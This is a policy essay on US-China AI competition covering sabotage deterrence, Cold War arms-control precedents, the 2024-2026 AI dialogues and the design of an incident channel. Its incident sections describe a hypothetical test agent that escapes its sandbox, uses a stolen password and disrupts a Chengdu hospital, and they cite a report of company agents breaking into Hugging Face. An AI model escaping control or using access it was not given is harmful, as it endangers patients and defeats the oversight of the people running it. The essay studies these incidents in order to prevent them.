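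If Fearon is right, a lead gives America less bargaining power than Aschenbrenner expected. China would also have less reason to attack to prevent that lead, but only if its leaders believe Fearon.

### Threats of sabotage and attack

A state that expects to lose a decisive race might attack the leading state to stop it from winning. Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The methods range from missiles and cyberattacks to bribery and assassination. The leading state might also attack to keep others from catching up.

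Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks like ordinary computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival were visibly going through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Mueller adds that China may not want to attack. If it plans to let the Americans do the expensive research and then copy them, destroying an American laboratory would be counterproductive.

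Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project covertly, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each state would know this in advance, so none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such threats would cost states less than a race and be less likely to fail.

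For this to work, states have to notice a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it. They also need a shared understanding of which projects would provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise that each government must also believe its rivals consider superintelligence decisive or extremely dangerous, because otherwise it has no reason to expect sabotage. This last condition is a problem at present, because a Chinese government that sees AI mainly as a tool for its factories would have little reason to attack an American laboratory, and American leaders who knew this would not be deterred. Washington could make the threat more believable by convincing Beijing that superintelligence would be decisive, but that might also convince Beijing to race.

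#### Detection

Large data centres are easy to see, but satellite images can't show whether one is being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state could attack because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system, especially if the rival had started to hide its work. Some progress comes from better algorithms, which do not depend on one large building. As training becomes more efficient and easier to spread over many sites, states may no longer need a huge data centre to go beyond today's most advanced systems. Sabotage might then delay superintelligence but could not prevent it permanently.

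The victim may also have trouble identifying the attacker. It would know who had fired a missile, but could easily mistake sabotage for an accident or blame the wrong country. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter sabotage by a state that expects to remain hidden. The victim could also retaliate for something its rival had not done.

#### Red lines

A missile test or a nuclear explosion is a fairly clear event, but AI improves gradually. States would have to decide what amount of computing power, test result or degree of automated research justified an attack, and they might have to change that limit as algorithms improved. Mueller describes a familiar problem with precise red lines, which make a threat more credible but also show an opponent how far it can safely go. A vague threat might keep the opponent further from the limit, but it makes a misunderstanding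 more likely. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a saying from nuclear history that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. A threat that both presidents understand might not deter a company that thinks its next model falls below the limit, or an official who has never heard of the limit.

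#### Escalation

MAIM is safest if covert sabotage works, because states can then avoid an open fight. But both governments have good reasons to protect their AI projects better, including the risk of theft, and AI may help them find and repair weaknesses. If better security stops sabotage and cyberattacks from working, a state can deter its rival only by threatening to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country.

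Threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter a rival from attacking the leading state's AI project. A state that is losing the race might be willing to give up its own project if it could destroy the leader's. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse than an attack on the rival's data centres, which brings both sides closer to an ordinary war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which is riskier. Any delay from deterrence could give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. But states that expect to sabotage each other for years would want AI systems that are good at outwitting and overpowering human opponents, and such systems might be especially hard to control.

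## Cold War talks in which the rivals judged a weapon differently

In the models, a state's willingness to pause depends heavily on how valuable it thinks the technology is. Nobody can check this for AI yet because the relevant Chinese and American documents are secret. For some older weapons, historians now have enough documents and memoirs to compare what governments believed with what they agreed to. The first case is a race during the Second World War in which one side completely misjudged the other.

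### The German bomb

According to Makhijani, the leading physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, all joined because they feared Hitler would get one first, since Germany had first-rate scientists who presumably understood what nuclear fission could do. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that German physicists were as clever as his own and that their government had drawn the same conclusions.

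The Germans knew much of the same physics, but they had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort, which they could not spare during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They gave the work a low priority at almost exactly the time the Americans moved from research to production. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the American mission that searched German laboratories, later told the Senate that top German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away". Time reported that they had also believed the Allies were even further from success. Bernstein and Cassidy write that the captured German scientists at first did not believe the news of Hiroshima. The scientists then came up with the story that they had deliberately held back to keep Hitler from winning, so their later statements are a poor guide to what they thought during the war.

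The Allies were slow to correct their mistake. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, because the British could easily follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that America was probably in a race. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense to some of the same men. Goudsmit concluded in November that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, but Groves still wanted to wait until his men had seized the German laboratories.

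Groves had good reason to be careful, since one German bomb could have destroyed much of London. But his doubts also helped justify his own project. No intelligence report could have removed them entirely, because a spy who found no bomb factory might have missed one.

A false belief about Germany had helped to start the American atomic bomb project, but the Americans continued it after they learned the truth. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who left in late 1944, as the only scientist to quit the project for moral reasons. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that few others at Los Alamos questioned the work, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan could not build a bomb. By then the project had other purposes. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science administrator, had discussed with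 the president in 1943 how the emphasis would change if the target were Japan. An American government that became certain China was not racing to AGI might likewise continue developing it for profit or military power.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. America and Germany were at war, so they had no talks that better information could have helped. Germany also worked in secret and had barely begun on a bomb, whereas China is only months behind America in AI and anyone can test its published models.

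### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, published a plan to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safer work to individual countries. The committee thought inspectors could never reliably tell a peaceful national plant from a military one. If no country was allowed to have such a plant, finding one would be enough to prove a violation.

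The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The controls would come into force in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only near the end.

Within two weeks of the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which uses Soviet sources that became available as the Cold War ended, says he thought the bomb had upset the world's balance of power. But in September 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. An American who believed him would have concluded that the Soviet Union saw little value in the bomb. In fact both governments considered it extremely valuable, and only Stalin's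 public statements suggested otherwise. Chinese officials' statements about AGI could be just as misleading.

Groves thought the American atomic monopoly might last as long as twenty years, while many scientists expected about five. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic bombs and then work out controls. The United States refused to disarm on a promise alone. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so the plan had no chance of working.

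Moscow had good reason to object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. During the transition, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its own programme and let foreigners survey its uranium and inspect its industry while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement then collapsed, Washington would have had an arsenal and a much better list of targets, and Moscow would have had neither bombs nor secrecy. Even if the plan succeeded, American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz also reviews, attribute the plan's failure to a wider set of causes, including growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic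 politics.

A fairer offer might not have changed the result. To prevent an arms race, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if they had told him. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Both still valued nuclear weapons then, but neither was asking the other to accept permanent inferiority. In the race models, too, a pause is harder for a follower to accept than for a leader.

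Nobody has built AGI, so the United States has no monopoly on it, and an agreement made now would not ask China to disarm while facing an armed rival. However, an agreement that froze the number of chips in each country would come close to asking that. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that nuclear energy consists of a well-defined set of techniques and needs materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. An authority that controlled uranium could therefore control the bomb. AI has many more uses. Advanced chips are its closest equivalent to uranium, but better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Critics whom Hatz cites add that private companies do most of the work on AI and that AI is harder to detect. She replies that a comparison can still be useful if it explains why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

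### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the atomic bomb. By 1969 the United States had decided it did not need its biological weapons, and President Nixon renounced them without waiting for other countries to do the same. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) reconstructs the decision from declassified documents. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But trials in the Pacific had shown that germs could be effective over very large areas, so the advisers' view that biological weapons had little military value applied mainly to states that already had nuclear ones.

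The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time of the signing, Nixon dismissed the treaty as meaningless in a conversation taped by his own recording system. A government that thinks it is giving up almost nothing has little reason to pay for inspections or argue with its rival about them.

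The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing. It set up Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research while it worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, include a May 1990 report in which a Politburo member described the programme to Mikhail Gorbachev.

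Moscow may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the United States still had a secret programme until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing. Washington may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of secret biological work. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had defied Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of toxins, which a suspicious Soviet official could have taken as proof of cheating.

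None of this shows that fear of American cheating caused the Soviet programme. Russia has not opened the military archives that might explain the decision. Leading Soviet biologists had also told the leadership that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible, and they wanted money to catch up with the West, which gave them an incentive to believe the worst about the Americans. Inspections could have reassured Moscow if it was afraid, or might have exposed the programme before 1989 if Moscow simply wanted the weapons.

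The outcome resembles the case in the models where one state pauses and the other races, each regardless of what its rival does. The United States found the treaty easy to sign because it had a low opinion of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union did not share that opinion, so the treaty did not restrain it. The United States could tolerate this because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A state that gave up AGI because it thought AGI was overrated would have no such protection if it was wrong.

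Biological weapons had almost no commercial value, and Nixon could close the American programme with an order. No president could give up frontier AI so easily, because private companies build it and earn money from it. A large AI project should also be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, which can fit inside an ordinary pharmaceutical plant. But a stolen or secretly copied AI model would be easier to hide, since it takes up even less room than a laboratory.

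### The Strategic Defense Initiative and Reykjavik

In March 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would try to develop a defence against nuclear missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". White House talking points quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* called it "our best hope of a safer world". Reagan wanted to keep such a defence even after the superpowers abolished their missiles, in case a madman built one. He compared this to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons.

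Soviet leaders thought a missile shield would help the United States attack first, because even an imperfect defence might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, describes another Soviet fear that Americans hardly noticed, that lasers in orbit could hit cities or command posts on the ground with almost no warning. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon, and that states judge weapons by their capabilities rather than by public statements about their purpose. American physicists who studied the idea for the State Department in 1986 found that attacking ground targets with such lasers was technically feasible but much less effective than using nuclear missiles. Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI was not intended for such attacks. Westwick points out that the Americans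 assumed the Soviets would make the same assessment, which was also Compton's mistake about the Germans.

#### What Soviet scientists advised

Soviet scientists were much less worried about SDI than their leaders were. Soon after Reagan's speech, the Soviet defence industry set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the commission's main conclusion was that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Scientists also suggested cheap ways to defeat a defence, such as decoys, faster boosters, and missiles that spin so that a laser cannot heat one spot for long. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?"

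The leadership had nevertheless approved a large programme of its own in July 1985, with missile defences on the ground and weapons in space. Podvig, using the same Kataev papers that contain the report on biological weapons, finds that many of the projects were older ones and that the defence industry used SDI to get more reliable funding for them. The scientists doubted missile defence, the generals feared it and the design bureaus wanted contracts, but an American analyst who saw this programme could easily have concluded that Moscow believed in missile defence.

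#### The summit and the change of position

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) publishes both American and Soviet records of the meeting. An American briefing paper had predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy". Instead he proposed halving strategic nuclear weapons and removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the two men then discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that research on SDI, the American missile defense program, stay in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. A Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

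Each side also misunderstood why the other was stubborn. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the Soviets had tied every agreement to a package aimed at "killing" SDI. Podvig argues that the Soviets mainly wanted cuts in offensive weapons and saw SDI as an obstacle to remove first.

The Soviet position softened quickly. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space. The National Security Archive published the notes of the Politburo's meeting on 26 February 1987 as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. In them, Gromyko suggests taking the SS-20, a Soviet intermediate-range missile, out of the package, although he calls this a step backwards. Two days after the meeting, Gorbachev publicly offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range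 missiles.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated a whole class of missiles and, according to the National Security Archive (2019), broke new ground in verification. The treaty did not limit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). At the signing summit in Washington, Gorbachev told Reagan that he thought the programme was a waste of money but that it was not his place to stop it.

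#### Why Moscow changed its mind

The documents give little support to the belief, held by some Americans, that SDI forced the Soviet Union to give in because it could not afford to compete. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added substantially to the burden on the economy. Moving money from the military to civilian needs did not become a prominent subject of internal Soviet discussion until about 1988, after the treaty. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports a milder view from Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, who has always felt that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War.

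Podvig's own explanation is that Soviet leaders became confident they could defeat SDI cheaply. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for plans to counter it. One idea was to give a heavy missile eight second stages, so that a defence would face many targets soon after launch. These plans probably helped Gorbachev complete the treaty, but they reached the Defence Council only in July 1987, five months after he had separated the missile negotiations from SDI. If confidence in countermeasures explains the February decision, it must have come from the scientists' earlier advice.

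A more dramatic account credits Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, with the change in Soviet policy. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986, and in February 1987 Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet linkage at a forum that Gorbachev attended. The timing fits, but Westwick doubts that Sakharov could have changed national policy by himself, because he had left weapons work in 1968 and had returned to Moscow only weeks before the forum.

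Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Soviet military planners had understood since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe. In 1985 the General Staff itself drafted the proposal for nuclear abolition that Gorbachev announced the following January. Gorbachev wanted to relieve the economy of the arms race, and he learned from his meetings with Reagan that the president sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He called the American Pershing II missiles in Europe "a gun pressed to our temple", so a treaty that removed them was valuable to him even if SDI continued.

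This last explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for why Gorbachev saved this particular part of the package. It also does not require him to have stopped worrying about SDI in February 1987. Westwick observes that the Soviets kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989.

The talks also changed what the Soviet Union was willing to build. In 1985 the leadership ordered the defence industry to rush a prototype laser weapon into orbit. By early 1987 officials were cancelling any experiment on the spacecraft that looked like a weapons test, because it might hurt the negotiations. The spacecraft launched in May but failed to reach orbit, and work on its successor had stopped by September. Podvig thinks negotiations gave political leaders an alternative to the confrontation the defence industry was recommending. Even before producing an agreement, talks on AI could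 similarly strengthen cautious officials in Beijing or Washington.

SDI is a poor model for AI in other ways. It was an unproven system with one main purpose, and Soviet engineers knew how to counter it. AI already works and earns money, and nobody knows of a cheap defence against a superintelligence. Nobody feared that SDI would escape its makers' control, so it lacked the shared danger that might persuade both countries to hold back on AI.

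### How much four cases can show

Officials in these cases repeatedly assumed that a rival would judge a weapon as they did. Compton made this mistake in 1942, and the American physicists made it in 1986. Officials also treated a rival as having one opinion when its scientists, soldiers and weapons makers disagreed. Americans trying to work out what "China" believes about AGI could easily make both mistakes.

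Cold War arms talks suggest that relative strength and the ability to check a rival matter at least as much as how each side values a weapon. The superpowers wanted nuclear weapons in both 1946 and 1987, but they reached an agreement only on the second occasion, when they were far more evenly matched and could inspect each other's missiles. In 1972 a treaty banning biological weapons was easy to reach because the United States thought they were nearly worthless, but the Soviet Union did not obey it.

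This inference is weak. Each outcome has several plausible causes, and the German case offers no evidence about agreement because there were no talks. The inference also depends heavily on which cases are chosen. The Soviet Union pursued missile defence in the 1960s but then, as Westwick notes, accepted American arguments that such defences undermined deterrence. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. If this case replaced the Biological Weapons Convention, the evidence would suggest that one rival can change another's mind about a weapon and so secure a lasting agreement.

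## Official contacts, incident channels and shared safety work

American and Chinese officials have spent far less time discussing AI than the two and a half years American and Soviet negotiators spent talking before their governments signed the missile defence treaty of 1972. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for dangerous incidents, but neither had published any rules for using the channel. The two sides can make such modest arrangements without agreeing about the value of AGI, because even a government that thinks AGI is impossible wants to know if a foreign AI agent is operating out of control in its hospitals' computer systems.

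### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks the previous November. The Americans sent technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, while a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese team. The White House said the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and China's foreign ministry said the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

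Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and they set up no way to check compliance. But the statement was short, the White House published it, and it concerned a single act that both militaries can recognise.

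When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trade officials then took up AI as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in the last sentence of its report on the economic talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system at the meeting and that chip export controls were not up for negotiation. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

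In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) calls these talks the first AI dialogue between the countries. They were the first of the new series, but the Geneva meeting took place more than two years earlier. The change of officials matters more than which talks came first, because Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegates lacked. However, a tariff dispute could now easily interrupt the work on AI.

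Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's foreign ministry published its own account the next day. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a communication channel for incidents.

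The American text establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the leaders agreed to use that term, while the Chinese text calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the ministry, when asked about the term, said China "respects the US side's wording". With that reply, the ministry politely declined to adopt the term.

The governments also differed on how the dialogue relates to global governance. On 28 September, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and would also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan quotes him. Trump told reporters that America was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according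 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody outside the talks knew what kind of notice each side would give the other.

### The November meetings

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent explained what Washington wanted from the dialogue. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

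At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). A *China Daily* editorial two days later supported talks on controlling AI's risks, but accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and most of what the public knows about their discussion of AI comes from Americans speaking afterwards. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the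 meeting included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That could refer to military decisions or equally to chatbots.

The Shenzhen understanding is much broader and much less clear than the Lima statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. For example, an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is at least formally involved.

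Trump gave no details of what his "joint guardrails" with Xi would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, which may count as the exchange that the September agreement promised for November. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said that officials had confirmed a separate dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026) published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, still treated the dialogue as upcoming. Only the Taiwanese report gives the date of 27 November, and there is no public confirmation that officials met that day. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in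 December at the G20 summit in Florida.

### What an incident channel needs

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires countries to report details including the time, the place and the likely spread of radiation. A neighbouring country that receives no warning can still measure the radiation, but an AI agent may leave traces that look just like the work of a foreign intelligence service, so the victim needs to be told what caused the incident as well as that it happened.

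Before governments can tell each other about serious incidents, they need to require companies to report them at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would both need such a system before they could agree on when to notify each other. Both countries have parts of one. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical networks to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. A Californian law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury. But the Chinese rules mainly apply to organisations that suffer incidents, and the Californian reports go to a state emergency office, which does not conduct foreign policy.

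The governments then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Engineers can often detect unauthorised access early, but it happens constantly and most cases are trivial. Harm is rarer and more important, but by the time anyone has confirmed it, the other government may already be preparing its response. The governments could use both thresholds, with access to a sensitive network triggering a notice between technical staff and harm triggering a call between senior officials.

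Deliberate attacks are harder for an incident channel to handle. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. No government will use the channel to announce its own attack. A government might report an attack by criminals on its territory, but only if it was confident that they did not work for one of its own agencies. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would also count as an incident. Including these would bring in subjects on which the governments are openly hostile.

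An incident channel also works only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese governments already have military telephone lines, but in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have often treated such calls as a favour to grant once relations improve, while American officials want to use them when relations are worst. Triolo thinks the AI channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at the existing safety institutes. Engineers have less reason than ministers to leave a call unanswered as a diplomatic message, though in a crisis they would probably still need permission to reply. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

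A useful notice would include when the agent started, which networks it entered, what addresses and passwords it is using, whether its developer has shut it down and whether copies may still be running. The recipient does not need the model's weights or training details. Even this short list is sensitive, because the recipient learns from it which of its defences an American agent can defeat, and the sender learns from a helpful reply how well the recipient monitors its networks. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two countries protect such information.

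Finally, the recipient should reply within a fixed time, even if only to confirm receipt and name the person handling the notice. Without a reply, the sender cannot tell whether the other government is calmly investigating or preparing to retaliate.

### An agent in a hospital network

Chan gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent on a Saturday afternoon in California, when it is early Sunday in China. The agent escapes from its test environment, finds a software supplier's stolen password and uses it to enter a hospital network in Chengdu. As it searches for files, it overloads the system that holds patient records. Doctors can no longer see test results, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.

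The company may not notice. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Chengdu hospital would discover the problem within minutes. If the hospital counts as a critical operator, Chinese officials would hear within an hour about an unexplained intrusion from American addresses.

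Even if the company notices at once, it may not know that the network belongs to a hospital, and its lawyers may want to establish the facts before admitting anything. Under the Californian law, an agent that has escaped but not yet hurt anyone might not count as a reportable loss of control. Even if the company did report it to the state office, the report would still have to reach Washington, where someone would decide whether it met the threshold for telling China. American intelligence agencies might object that the notice would reveal a software flaw they were using themselves.

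Suppose the notice goes out six hours after the break-in and reaches a Chinese trade official who does not know whom to call in Chengdu. If it goes to the internet regulator instead, the regulator may have to consult the security ministry, which may believe the notice is a cover story. The security minister warned in September that American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure.

Chinese officials would have reason to be suspicious, because a state that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also say it was an accident. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate, and that an innocent government would send a notice in 90% of cases and a guilty one in 60%. The notice then lowers their estimate only to 40%. Suppose the notice also contains the commands that stop the agent and the logs that show how it escaped. If they think a guilty government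 would send all of this in only 10% of cases, and an innocent one still in 90%, their estimate falls to 10%.

With these numbers, having a channel can also be dangerous. If no notice arrives, the same officials should raise their estimate from 50% to 80%, because they expected an innocent government to warn them. Without a channel, they would have learned very little from silence. If both sides trust a channel but companies fail to supply it with information, it could therefore make an accident look more like an attack.

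The example becomes harder if the agent runs on a Chinese model and the hospital is in Ohio. China's leading models have open weights, so anyone could be running the agent, on computers in Frankfurt, for example. The Chinese developer would have no logs and no way to stop it. The Chinese government could honestly say it knew nothing, and the US government could not easily tell whether this was true or a refusal to help. A notice from the developer's government works best for closed models that the developer runs itself, so it suits American companies better than Chinese ones. For open models, the duty to report would have to fall on whoever runs the agent or rents out the computers.

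### Safety work that rivals can share

In the early 1960s American officials publicly described permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. They hoped the Soviet Union would fit similar locks. A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, so the United States could share the idea even with its main nuclear rival. Much AI safety work is harder to share with a rival, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and possibly a better weapon.

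Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess whether working together on each kind of research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that research on ways to verify agreements and on shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to do together. Because their answer depends on the project, a government can refuse one and accept another without changing its view of the other country.

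The table applies the same three questions to work the Chinese and American governments have discussed or might discuss. The judgements are rough, and a badly designed project could leak more than the last column suggests.

| Shared work | What each side hands over | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Agreed words for incidents, agents and human control | Almost nothing |
| Safety procedures | Rules for isolating, monitoring and shutting down agents | Little, unless they describe a particular system |
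| Incident reports | How an agent escaped and how its developer stopped it | Weak points in networks and controls |
| Test methods | Tasks and scoring rules | Ideas for training a model to do something dangerous |
| Test results | Scores of named models | How far each side has got |
| Ways to check an agreement | Designs for hardware and software | Possible ways around the checks |

Definitions can be hard to agree on, even though they look like the easiest place to start. The two governments do not use the same name for their own dialogue. Officials who translate "loss of control" need to know whether it means an agent that ignores one command or an AI that nobody can ever switch off. Otherwise, one side might report the first kind every week while the other waited for the second before reporting anything. A shared glossary with a dozen worked examples would take little work and would expose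 disagreements before an accident did.

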